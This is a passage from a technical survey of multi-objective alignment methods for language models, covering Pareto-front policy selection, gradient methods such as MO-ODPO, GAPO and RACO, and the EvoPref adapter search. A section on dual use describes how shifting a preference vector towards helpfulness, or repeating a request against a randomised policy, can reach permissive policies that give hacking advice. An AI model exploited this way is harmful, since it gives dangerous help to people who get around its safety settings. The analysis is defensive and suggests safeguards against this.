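where r_min and r_max list the lowest and highest reward on each objective, and ⊙ means that each weight multiplies the range of its own objective. For the example front and the vector (0.8, 0.2), W is (0.78, 0.42). C lies 0.02 from the ray and A lies 0.15 from it, so C is the better match. With two objectives on the same scale, every point on this ray has equal weighted shortfalls, so on a dense front the ray and the Tchebyshev distance lead to the same policy. With three or more objectives they can differ.

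Gu and colleagues use the ray to select training examples rather than finished policies. For each preference, they fine-tune a model on the examples whose scores lie closest to the ray. Like the angle, distance from the ray doesn't distinguish B from E, since both lie exactly on the ray for equal weights. The team avoids this problem by first restricting the data to examples on or near the Pareto front.

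### What else changes the choice

Rescaling an objective changes the meaning of its weight, so programs often normalise the scores to run from 0 to 1. If a program takes the range from the candidates, a policy that nobody would choose can affect which policy users get. Suppose the front also contains Z, the policy at (0.05, 0.91) that refuses almost everything. Without Z, C has the highest equally weighted sum after normalising. Adding Z increases the width of the helpfulness range from 0.60 to 0.85, which shrinks the normalised differences in helpfulness between the other policies. D now has the highest sum, at 0.64 to C's 0.54. Fixing the range before the search, or removing policies like Z before normalising, avoids this.

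The ideal point also has to be estimated. Kong and colleagues define it as the highest reward that any policy could attain on each objective, which nobody knows for a language model. The best score found so far can be used instead, but the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If the estimate for harmlessness rises by about one standard error on 256 prompts, from 0.90 to 0.92, the Euclidean distance selects B instead of C, while the Tchebyshev distance still selects B. If the estimate is too low, a policy that scores above it is treated as if it fell short, because Kong and colleagues use the absolute difference between the score and the ideal.

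Where the front has gaps, a small change in the stated preference can cause a large change in the chosen policy. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.36 to 0.38, the policy closest by Tchebyshev distance changes from D to B, and harmlessness drops from 0.90 to 0.55. No policy on this front has a harmlessness score between those two values, so a user who wants 0.70 cannot get it, but every formula still returns a "closest" policy. A program should therefore show the policy's scores along with its name, so that the user can see when the match is poor.

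Random error matters most when candidates are nearly tied. C's equally weighted sum is only 0.01 higher than A's. If each policy's two scores are pass rates on 256 prompts, with prompts drawn separately for each policy and independent errors, A will appear better than C about 35% of the time. Scoring both policies on 2,000 held-out prompts reduces this to about 14%. Choosing A by mistake lowers the user's weighted sum by only 0.01, but gives the user a policy with a harmlessness of 0.30 instead of 0.42.

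A program can also correct for luck statistically. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) proposes choosing the final model by its posterior mean, an estimate of its true reward that lowers scores that are partly luck. With several objectives, this can change the balance between them, because the estimates for a noisier objective move closer together and have less influence on a weighted sum. Using held-out scores avoids this change in balance.

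### Asking people what they want

Before asking users for weights, developers can check whether the objectives conflict enough for the weights to matter. Lee and colleagues measured this conflict in labelled response pairs, before any training (*Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, 2026). If the conflict is low, one policy may serve almost everyone, and a preference setting adds little.

If the objectives do conflict, the simplest interface lets the user enter percentages. The gradient-based system of Lee and colleagues takes them in the prompt, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." These are easy to write, but a user could mistake the percentages, which are weights in a weighted sum of rewards, for shares of the response. Probably few people could state such weights reliably for reward models they have never seen.

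Methods from multi-objective decision making use other kinds of information from the user, such as a minimum level for an objective, as in the background section. Once a front exists, the user can see how each minimum limits the other objectives. In the example, raising the minimum for harmlessness from 0.42 to 0.43 lowers the best available helpfulness from 0.80 to 0.55. A user who sees this may decide that 0.42 is enough.

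Users can also state the scores they would like, without knowing whether any policy achieves them. If a user asks for (0.70, 0.60), the program can select the policy whose largest shortfall from that request is smallest. The largest shortfall is 0.15 for B, 0.18 for C, 0.30 for A and 0.40 for D, so the user gets B. Rewards-in-Context also takes requested scores, but as part of the prompt to a single model. Lee and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the range of each reward is known. Users also need some idea of the range to make realistic requests.

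With pairwise questions, the user doesn't have to give any numbers. The user compares two policies, preferably by reading their responses to the same prompts, and the program infers the weights from the answers. If the program assumes a weighted sum, preferring C to A implies a weight below 0.55 on helpfulness, and preferring C to D implies one above 0.49, so these two answers identify the weights quite precisely. But a user who prefers B to both C and D contradicts every weighted sum, since the first preference requires a weight below 0.35 and the second requires one above 0.58. The program would have to treat these reasonable answers as a mistake. Under the Tchebyshev distance, they are consistent with any weight from 0.37 to 0.58.

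With two objectives, a program can find a user's favourite policy without inferring weights. It can order the policies from most helpful to most harmless and ask the user to compare neighbouring pairs. If the user likes policies less the further they are from the favourite, each answer shows on which side the favourite lies, and five questions are enough for 20 policies. A front with three objectives has no such order. The archives in EvoPref held 187 policies on average, and eliminating one policy per question would take 186 questions. Guo and colleagues describe 34% of their archived policies as mainly helpful, 28% as mainly safe and 38% as balanced. It would be more practical for a user to choose one of these groups and then compare a few policies within it.

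Some systems learn from comparisons during training instead of applying them to a finished front. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) personalises a model from pairwise labels. It criticises earlier methods of choosing which comparisons to collect for considering only uncertainty about a single reward and ignoring the trade-offs between objectives. Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, have a language model write several partial reward functions and fit their weights to human preferences. They report better results than expert-designed rewards on most tasks, but the policies they train are not language models. Neither approach shows users the available trade-offs before they give their preferences.

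### How the two published systems choose

Evolutionary Soups follows the textbook procedure. Kong and colleagues normalise the rewards, take the user's preference vector, and select from the final set the policy with the best weighted sum or the best Tchebyshev distance. The set contains at most 20 policies for two objectives and 40 for three, so selection takes almost no time. Their printed formula takes the maximum in both cases, which would return the worst match by distance. But their appendix treats lower distances as better, so the program presumably takes the minimum distance. They do not settle which formula to use for a given user, although in the example that choice alone decides between B and C.

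A request for instructions on hacking a computer network illustrates the selection. The policy for the vector (1, 0), which puts all the weight on helpfulness, gave operational advice. The policy for equal weights declined, explained that the activity is illegal and pointed to legitimate resources on network security. The policy for (0, 1) simply refused.

| Preference vector | Helpfulness | Safety |
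|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The third policy scores 0.05 higher than the second on safety and 0.35 lower on helpfulness. Under a weighted sum, the bare refusal is better only for a user who puts less than an eighth of the weight on helpfulness. These scores are for single responses, whereas the system selects policies by their average scores, so the example shows what a preference vector can change but not how often it does.

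EvoPref returns its whole archive and has no general rule for matching a preference vector. However, Guo and colleagues also report results for one adapter, EvoPref-Best, which is the most harmless adapter with "acceptable" helpfulness. This rule uses a minimum level of helpfulness rather than a distance. The main text does not give the minimum, although it elsewhere describes a helpfulness of 0.72 as acceptable. A small change in the minimum can change which adapter is selected. On the example front, a minimum of 0.30 selects D, which has a harmlessness of 0.90, while a minimum of 0.31 selects B, which has a harmlessness of 0.55.

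On 500 adversarial prompts, 93.8% of EvoPref-Best's responses were safe, compared with 91.2% for the standard EvoPref result. Choosing for safety lowered accuracy only slightly on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements, from 75.5% to 74.8%. But Llama Guard, the classifier used in the adversarial test, had also scored harmlessness during the search, so part of the safety gain may come from the classifier's errors.

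*MOAE* (2026) combines the two ideas for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. It keeps the non-dominated candidates and then applies the stated preference, subject to constraints. The candidates differ in their instructions, not their weights, so the search takes much less compute and a new one can be run for each request.

### Choosing from the models of a plain evolution strategy

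A simpler system would perturb a model's weights as a plain evolution strategy does, keep the perturbed models that no other dominates, and return the one nearest to a preference vector. As of October 2026, no published method appears to do all three steps, although several do some of them.

The closest method is RandOpt, introduced in *Neural Thickets*. It adds random noise to the pretrained weights many times, scores each perturbed model on a set of prompts and keeps the best K. All K models then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the majority answer. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* explains that RandOpt samples models like an evolution strategy but keeps them instead of merging them into one update step. RandOpt ranks the models by a single reward, so it has no Pareto front and doesn't use a preference vector.

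In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues use an ES to train a model on the preferences of a population of people. Each worker in large-scale ES only has to return one number, the fitness of its perturbed model, so different workers can feasibly apply different preferences. The result is one shared model, so individual users have no set of policies to choose from.

RandOpt would need few changes to become the missing method. The program would score each perturbed model with several reward models, store the non-dominated perturbed models as random seeds, and select one by Tchebyshev distance. It would also have to drop the majority vote, because open-ended responses rarely match word for word and a vote would mix the trade-offs the user wanted to choose between. Each request would then need one response instead of K. With 1,000 perturbed models and 256 prompts, the search would generate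 256,000 responses, fewer than the 409,600 in an EvoPref run.

It is unclear whether the resulting front would be good. *Neural Thickets* reports that on some tasks most random perturbations improve accuracy, which suggests that useful models are easy to find. But that result concerns one score at a time, and a front needs models that balance several scores differently. All the perturbed models also lie at almost the same distance from the original weights, so a single round of noise cannot reach policies that require larger changes. A natural test would compare this front's hypervolume with EvoPref's for the same number of responses, using held-out prompts for both.

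### Less safe policies are as easy to pick

The formula that selects a cautious policy for one user can select a permissive policy for another just as easily. Kong and colleagues call this a dual-use problem. They warn that an adversary with their expert models and the evolved front could obtain a less safe configuration without retraining, by shifting the preference vector towards helpfulness. They therefore present the system as a research framework rather than a recipe for deployment. Guo and colleagues also warn that the search itself could discover harmful policies that nobody intended. They advise developers to inspect the archive and set up monitoring before deployment.

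An adversary who has all the files probably gains little from the front, because one of the expert models in Evolutionary Soups was trained for helpfulness alone and the adversary could run it directly. The front matters more in a hosted service that lets users set their own preference vector, where a person with no technical skill or access to the weights could enter (1, 0) and ask for instructions on hacking a network.

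A developer can reduce this risk by removing policies below a minimum harmlessness before users choose. In the example, a minimum of 0.40 removes A, and a user who enters (1, 0) gets C. The developer should delete these policies from the service, not just hide them, and could let only trusted customers choose from the permissive end of the range. However, the minimum applies to an average over prompts, so a policy that passes may still give dangerous answers to a few of them. The average also comes from prompts like those in the search. Kong and colleagues offer no guarantees for adversarial prompts or new kinds of prompt, and they recommend validating a selected policy again before using it in a new domain.

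## Gradient-based methods with the same aim

Most research on balancing several preferences in a language model trains policies with gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in weight space in which the objective rises fastest. Reinforcement learning estimates it from sampled responses:

gₖ = E[ (rₖ(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where rₖ is the reward for objective k, b(x) is the policy's average reward for prompt x, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the response y more likely fastest. Following gₖ makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. An evolution strategy has to find a similar direction by comparing randomly perturbed models, whereas backward passes through a single model give an entry of gₖ for every weight.

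A program with several objectives has to combine them somewhere, whether in the reward, the weights of finished models, the prompt or the gradients.

### A separate run for each weighting

MORLHF, the method from the background section, trains a policy for one preference vector w by maximising

E[ Σₖ wₖrₖ(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ).

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights come in steps of 0.1, there are 11 preference vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

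In theory, much of this training is redundant. With a weighted sum as the reward, the formula from the section on scoring for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( Σₖ wₖrₖ(x, y) / β ).

Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone. Multiplying out the exponentials shows that π_w is proportional to π₁ raised to the power w₁ times π₂ raised to the power w₂. These two policies therefore determine the best policy for every weighting. Some methods combine the specialised policies' outputs while generating a response, but Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that this makes every response take more computation.

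### Interpolating between specialists

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages the specialists' weights instead of their probabilities. It trains one model per objective from a common starting point, which gives weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. For a user with the preference vector w, the program then computes

θ(w) = Σₖ wₖθₖ

and runs the resulting model.

If each objective falls with the squared distance from its own specialist, at the same rate in every direction, the weighted sum of the objectives peaks exactly at the average, θ(w). Real objectives don't curve so evenly. Suppose the specialists differ along a direction that strongly affects helpfulness but not harmlessness. The best compromise would keep the helpful specialist's position along that direction, but the average moves away from it and loses helpfulness without improving harmlessness.

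Tests disagree about how well Rewarded Soups, which blends specialist policies, compares with training on several objectives at once. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared it with MORLHF on Mistral-7B, using the same preference vectors for both, and the MORLHF front completely dominated the Rewarded Soups front. Gupta and colleagues blended specialists trained with a different algorithm, online DPO. Their front was wide, with the highest score of any method on each single objective, but its middle compromises were weaker than those of a policy trained on both objectives at once. Gupta and colleagues attribute this weakness to the specialists doing poorly on the reward they were not trained for. Li and colleagues' specialists were extremely one-sided, which may be why blending worked so badly in their test.

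Blending also requires a service to compute new weights for each request if its users all have different preference vectors. Adapters reduce this work, but Gupta and colleagues still consider it computationally demanding when there are many objectives.

### One policy that takes the preference as input

Gupta and colleagues' own method, MO-ODPO (multi-objective online direct preference optimisation), trains a single policy for all preference vectors by writing the vector into the prompt. Each training step begins by drawing a random preference vector, rounded to one decimal place. The program puts a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the prompt x, which gives a longer prompt x′, and the policy generates two responses to it. The reward models score both responses without seeing the added line. The response with the higher weighted sum becomes the winner y⁺ and the other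 the loser y⁻. The program then changes the weights to reduce

log( 1 + exp(−βΔ) ), where Δ = log[ π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x′) ] − log[ π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′) ].

Δ grows as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the starting model. The loss is the one used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without scoring each response separately.

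Suppose one response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With the vector (0.8, 0.2), the weighted sums are 0.70 and 0.54, so the first response is preferred. With (0.2, 0.8), they are 0.40 and 0.66, so the second is preferred. The policy can fit both preferences only by conditioning its output on the added line that gives the vector.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, trading off helpfulness against harmlessness on one dataset and summary quality against factual accuracy on another. They generated responses for 11 preference vectors and gave all methods comparable compute. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned policy trained by reinforcement learning, but not that of the DPO specialists. Because these results relied on scores from the reward models used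 in training, the team also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. A response won if it was better on one quality and at least as good on the other, and if the verdict stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the other methods.

A conditioned policy can also fail to use the preference. When the preference vectors sampled in training on helpfulness and harmlessness were mostly extreme, the policy could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, sampling mostly balanced vectors made all the responses cluster around one trade-off. Gupta and colleagues avoided both problems by tuning the sampling distribution for each dataset. They acknowledge that the weights in the prompt can guide the response but not guarantee it. An archive of separate policies is more predictable,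 because each policy's average scores are known before anyone chooses it.

Panacea, published in 2024, puts the preference into the model's weights instead of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues describe it as combining training on many weightings with a low-rank adapter based on singular value decomposition. ESSA searches over the same decomposition without gradients.

### Combining gradients that conflict

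The methods so far train on weighted sums of rewards or blend models trained on single ones. A weighted sum can raise its total by sacrificing one objective. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri described in 2012, looks instead for a step that improves every objective. It solves

minimise ‖ Σₖ αₖgₖ ‖², with αₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ αₖ = 1,

and moves the weights in the direction d = Σₖ αₖgₖ. The program chooses the αₖ afresh at every step, so they are not the user's preferences.

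In the example from the section on evolution strategies, the update for helpfulness was (0.036, −0.022) and the update for harmlessness was (−0.016, 0.032). With these as the two gradients, a weighted sum using the vector (0.8, 0.2) gives the step (0.026, −0.011), which raises helpfulness and lowers harmlessness. MGDA gives helpfulness a coefficient of 0.456 and harmlessness 0.544, so d is (0.0077, 0.0074). This step is much shorter, but it raises both objectives by the same amount.

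MGDA stops when the shortest combination has length zero. The policy is then Pareto stationary, which means that, to a first approximation, no small change to the weights improves all objectives at once. Every policy on the true front that training can adjust freely meets this condition, but so do many policies that are not on the front. The condition depends only on the immediate surroundings of the current weights, so Policy B could be Pareto stationary even if a policy at (0.82, 0.60) existed elsewhere in weight space. A policy at a peak of helpfulness is Pareto stationary however harmful it is, because its helpfulness gradient is zero and α can put all the weight on that gradient. A Pareto stationary policy may also make a trade-off that doesn't suit the user.

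Li and colleagues identify a further weakness in MGDA, which they try to correct with their own method, GAPO. MGDA looks for the shortest combination of the gradients, so short gradients dominate the result. For two gradients at right angles, with lengths of 10 and 1, MGDA gives the long one a coefficient of only 0.01 and improves both objectives equally slowly, although the first could improve much faster. GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest combination. With p = 1, the first objective improves ten times as fast as the second, and with p = 2, a hundred times as fast. Objectives with longer gradients therefore improve faster, while every objective still improves.

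Their results on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, were as follows.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |
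| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA, though most of the gain is in harmlessness. The same reward models were used for training and for these scores, so the table cannot reveal over-optimisation. GPT-4o also judged the responses for helpfulness on 129 prompts and for harmlessness on 83, and p = 1 was clearly better than p = 2 in this evaluation. The experiments used only one starting model.

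GAPO as described returns one compromise. To serve different users, Li and colleagues add P-GAPO, which skips the minimisation and takes the step

Σₖ λₖ · gₖ / ‖gₖ‖,

where λ is the user's preference vector. P-GAPO beat MORLHF when the two weights were 0.4 and 0.6 and was slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. However, it loses the guarantee that every objective improves, and it has a stranger property. All the gradients now have length 1, so when λ is (0.6, 0.4), the harmlessness term can never cancel the helpfulness term. With exact gradients, helpfulness would keep rising until it reached a peak, just as it would with the vector (1, 0). The different trade-offs on the P-GAPO front must therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

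### Making conflict resolution affordable

MGDA needs a separate gradient for each objective, and each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each. GAPO avoids storing these full gradients by computing its coefficients from the last layer alone, so its guarantee doesn't strictly cover the rest of the network.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which works with advantages instead of comparing gradients. An advantage measures how much better a generated token turned out than the policy's usual result. He and Maghsudi show that the length of the combined gradient cannot exceed the size of the combined advantage times a factor that is the same for all objectives. They therefore minimise the combined advantage, a problem with a simple solution. PAMA first replaces every negative advantage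 with zero, so the solution for a single token is the smallest advantage. A token with advantages of 1.2 and 0.3 counts as 0.3, and a token with 1.2 and −0.4 counts as zero. As a result, PAMA reinforces only what helps on every objective and never directly discourages a bad response.

He and Maghsudi illustrate the saving with an example of ten objectives and ten billion weights, where MGDA needs about 10¹² operations to find its coefficients and PAMA needs ten. The difference is less dramatic than it looks, because a model uses roughly two operations per weight to generate a token, so 10¹² operations would generate only about 50 tokens. PAMA mainly saves memory and backward passes, and it saves less of both when training changes only a small adapter.

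PAMA outperformed MORLHF and an approximate version of MGDA on GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, and the largest model fitted on a single graphics card. But every test paired response length with positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. Length is easy to increase and need not conflict with the others, so these tests provide little evidence about trading off helpfulness against harmlessness. He and Maghsudi say that at the Pareto stationary point PAMA reaches, no objective can improve without another getting worse. That holds only for small steps, and their proof applies to the objectives after the negative advantages have been removed.

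*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, which keeps the user's preference vector and needs no reward models. Each objective has its own DPO loss, computed from labelled pairs. RACO starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀, and adds a correction whose length is a fixed fraction c of g₀'s length. It chooses the correction to help whichever objective would otherwise do worst. In the two-weight example with c at 0.4, the step for (0.8, 0.2) changes from (0.026, −0.011) to (0.021, −0.001), and harmlessness still falls, but only about half as fast.

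Chen and colleagues found that in large models the correction often went too far towards the objective the user cared less about. They therefore cap each objective's share at its preference weight. If the correction would be 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness for a user with the vector (0.8, 0.2), the cap reduces the harmlessness share to 20%. The two shares then total 50%, so harmlessness makes up 40% of the capped correction. When the correction consists entirely of one objective, as in the two-weight example, the cap changes nothing, because the program rescales the correction to its fixed length afterwards.

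Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summarization and safety, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In one set of 92,858 summary pairs, the better summary was the longer one 60% of the time, so quality and conciseness conflicted. RACO had the best front on the summary tasks. For safety, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two rival methods on four models. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of the time. With equal weights, it won between 47.0% and 71.1%, and fell below 50% in three of the eight comparisons. The percentages fit a test on 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win, which would give a standard error of about five points and make many of the differences uncertain.

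Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods of this kind stop at a mediocre compromise because they require every step to avoid harming any objective. Reaching a much better policy may require letting one objective get worse temporarily. Their method, PLC, therefore reduces the penalty for a token that hurts one objective when it helps the others.

With three or more objectives, this resembles a majority overruling a minority, but with only two, either objective can overrule the other. Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.2 on helpfulness and −0.8 on harmlessness, and the weights are equal. A weighted sum gives −0.3, so the token becomes less likely. With the setting that worked best in one of the paper's tests, PLC shrinks the penalty by 96% and the total rises to 0.09, so the token becomes more likely. Letting helpfulness overrule harmlessness in this way seems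 risky.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless report good results. An AI judge scored their 8-billion-parameter policy at 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO and 4.03 and 8.33 for Rewarded Soups. Scores for individual responses varied by about two points around these averages. The judge also gave a 1-billion-parameter model a slightly higher overall score than the 8-billion one, so it was probably not very sensitive to quality. Removing the reduced penalties made the rewards level off lower, but that change turns PLC into a weighted sum, so it doesn't test the claim about MGDA.

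### Training a whole set for hypervolume

Each of these conflict-resolving runs produces one policy. Mukherjee and colleagues' HaM (hypervolume maximisation method) uses gradients to train a set of policies together. For each policy and objective, HaM measures how much probability the policy gives to the responses in a fixed dataset, giving more weight to responses that score well on that objective. It rescales the results to between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the policies to increase the hypervolume of the set.

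In the example front, with hypervolume measured from (0, 0), a small gain in C's helpfulness increases the hypervolume at a rate of 0.12, because A already covers everything below 0.30 on harmlessness. A small gain in C's harmlessness increases it at a rate of 0.25. The gradient therefore moves C mainly towards harmlessness, where the gap to its neighbour is wider. Policy E has a zero gradient because B dominates it, and a slightly better E would still add no hypervolume. An evolutionary search would discard E and replace it with another candidate.

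HaM's policies share one network but have separate final layers, which turn its last internal state into token probabilities. Five policies therefore take little more memory than one. The published formula for hypervolume sums over every non-empty subset of the policies, which means 31 terms for five policies but over four billion for 32. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area, and adding up rectangular strips would avoid the sum over subsets.

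Mukherjee and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 6.7 billion weights. For harmlessness against humour, HaM dominated both rival methods in all three tests. For helpfulness against harmlessness, it dominated both in one test, one in another and neither in the third. The fronts are hard to interpret because each point shows one policy's score on one cluster of prompts, so a policy can supply several points, some of which may only reflect easy prompts.

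### Can gradients reach a dent in the front?

As the previous section showed, no weighted sum selects B, because it lies in a dent (a non-convex part) of the example front. One argument for evolutionary search is that gradient methods cannot reach such policies, whereas selection by dominance keeps them.

The limit comes from the weighted sum, so an evolutionary program that selected by weighted sum would discard B too. MORLHF has this limit, and so in effect does RACO, since Chen and colleagues prove that it converges to stationary points of the weighted loss. But a gradient method can instead reduce the Tchebyshev distance by always raising the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. Starting from C with equal weights, it would raise harmlessness until the two shortfalls were equal, which is the trade-off that B offers. HaM can also keep a policy in a dent, since improving B on either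 objective increases the hypervolume.

There is a more basic objection to the argument. Suppose a system tosses a coin before each response and uses C for heads and D for tails. This is itself a policy, because it gives every prompt a probability distribution over responses. Its average scores are

½ · (0.80, 0.42) + ½ · (0.30, 0.90) = (0.55, 0.66),

so it dominates B. The same trick fills any dent. It doesn't require moving further from the original model either, because the KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the average for its parts. If every probability distribution over responses were available, the true front would have no dents, and B would not be on it.

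A user may still want B because it would behave in a consistently moderate way, whereas the coin-tossing system may give someone full instructions once and refuse the same question the next time. The average also makes the system look safer than it is, since an adversary who repeats a dangerous request five times has a 97% chance of reaching C at least once. Tossing the coin once per user would make the behaviour consistent, but then half the users would get C, half would get D, and none would get the compromise.

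A single model may also be unable to reproduce the mixture. It would have to pick one style at the start of each response and keep to it rather than blend the two. Small adapters may not have the capacity for this, and averaging the weights of C and D does not produce such a mixture. The front may therefore well have non-convex regions when limited to policies that one adapter can express. Storing both adapters and choosing between them at random outside the model solves this problem with little overhead, if the inconsistency is acceptable.

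It is unclear whether non-convex regions of the front matter in practice. In Li and colleagues' table, an even mixture of the two single-objective policies would score about 1.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, worse than the starting model on both. GAPO with p = 1 scores 7.5 and 7.9. This front therefore bulges far outwards between its extremes, and weighted sums can find the points on a front of this shape. Non-convexity is a weak reason to prefer evolution unless someone first shows that a real model's front has a non-convex region.

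### How the approaches compare

The better reasons to consider evolutionary search are practical. It needs no backward passes, so it takes little more memory than generating responses does. It also works with any score and produces many policies with known trade-offs. It doesn't clearly need fewer responses, since two passes of MO-ODPO over 100,000 prompts, with two responses per prompt, would generate 400,000 responses, about as many as an EvoPref run. MO-ODPO also has to compute backward passes, but it produces a policy that accepts any preference vector.

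None of the guarantees in the table promises that a method will find the true front of a language model.

| Approach | Training runs | Memory in training | Models stored | Control after training | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One per preference vector | One policy and its gradients | One per preference vector | Choice among trained policies | Best weighted sum in theory; a stationary point at most in practice |
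| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | One policy and its gradients | One per objective | Any preference vector, by averaging weights | Exact only if all objectives curve alike |
| MO-ODPO | One | One policy and its gradients | One | Any preference vector, in the prompt | None that the policy follows the vector |
| MGDA, GAPO, PAMA | One per policy | Up to one gradient per objective; less for GAPO and PAMA | One per run | None | Pareto stationarity, under idealised assumptions |
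| RACO | One per preference vector | One gradient per objective | One per preference vector | Choice among trained policies | Pareto stationarity that respects the weights, under idealised assumptions |
| HaM | One for the whole set | One shared network, its gradients and several final layers | One network with several final layers | Choice among the set | A limit on the error from using small batches |
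| Evolutionary search over adapters | One search with many candidates | One model without gradients, plus the adapters | One base model and an archive of adapters | Choice among stored policies | Theorems about bit strings, not language models |

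## EvoPref: evolving a population of adapters

EvoPref is a genetic algorithm that evolves LoRA adapters for a single language model and stores the good ones in an archive. Guo and colleagues released it in May 2026 to counter preference collapse, the tendency of gradient-based preference training to produce a narrow range of behaviour that doesn't reflect differences in what people want.

To see how collapse can happen, suppose 60% of raters prefer concise answers and 40% prefer thorough ones. The standard model of choices assumes that all raters share one reward, so the reward model gives concise answers a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a concise answer by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that used to give both kinds equally often now answers concisely 98% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer thorough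 answers. EvoPref keeps many policies so that different users can have different ones.

### The algorithm

The base model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose weights stay frozen. Each member of the population is an adapter of rank 16 on the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each attention layer. The query matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the value matrix has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, and there are 32 layers, so an adapter has

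32 × 16 × (8,192 + 5,120) = 6,815,744 weights.

The population has 32 adapters. In each generation, the program does the following:

1. It scores the adapters on 256 prompts. A reward model rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the classifier Llama Guard labels each response safe or unsafe. For honesty, each adapter answers 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.
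2. It chooses parents in the same way as NSGA-II.
3. It makes children by crossover, with probability 0.3, and by adding normally distributed noise to the weights. The noise scale σ starts at 0.01.
4. It selects 32 survivors with NSGA-II's layers and crowding distances.
5. It updates the grid archive, which has ten divisions per objective, or 1,000 cells.

After 50 generations and about 1,600 scored adapters, the program returns the archive.

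The noise scale σ follows the one-fifth rule, which dates from early work on evolution strategies. The program increases σ if more than a fifth of mutations succeed and reduces it if fewer do. This works well with one objective, because about half of all very small mutations are improvements, so σ stops shrinking before it reaches zero. With three objectives, the rule's behavior depends on how success is defined. If the directions that improve the three objectives are at right angles to each other, only one in eight very small mutations improves all three. Because this is below one fifth, a rule that counted only children that dominate their parents would keep shrinking σ indefinitely. Counting every child that survives selection would avoid this.

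### What crossover does to an adapter

EvoPref's crossover blends the parents' B matrices and their A matrices separately. This keeps the child's rank at 16 or less, but it also adds the cross terms described in the section on random weight changes, so the child isn't the average of its parents. For an equal blend, the error is

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) − ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) = −¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The error is small if the parents nearly agree on either factor, and large if they differ on both.

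For example, two parents might be rank-1 adapters on a 2×2 matrix. One has (1, 0) for both factors, which adds 1 to the top-left entry. The other has (0, 1) for both, which adds 1 to the bottom-right entry. Averaging these two changes would add 0.5 to each of those entries. The crossover child instead has (0.5, 0.5) for both factors, so it adds 0.25 to all four entries. It keeps half as much of each parent's change as the average would, and it changes two entries that neither parent changed. Reversing the sign of both factors leaves their product unchanged, so two parents that differ only in this way behave identically. But their child's factors are all zero, so the child is the base model.

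Selection can discard children like these, and crossover seems to help, since coverage fell from 82.5% to 79.0% without it. The ablations don't include a version that averages the products, so they don't show whether preserving the rank is worth the error.

Blending can also cause problems in particular layers. Cao, Gou and colleagues found in *Evolutionary Negative Module Pruning for Better LoRA Merging* that some adapter layers lower the merged model's performance, and they propose a pruning method to locate them. Blending whole adapters would pass such layers on to the child.

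### The experiment and its results

Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with seven other methods. Four use gradients: DPO, its relatives IPO and KTO, and ORPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reference policy. The others are single-objective CMA-ES, MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA. All methods used the HH-RLHF data and adapters of the same size. The team ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and a budget of 48 GPU-hours per run.

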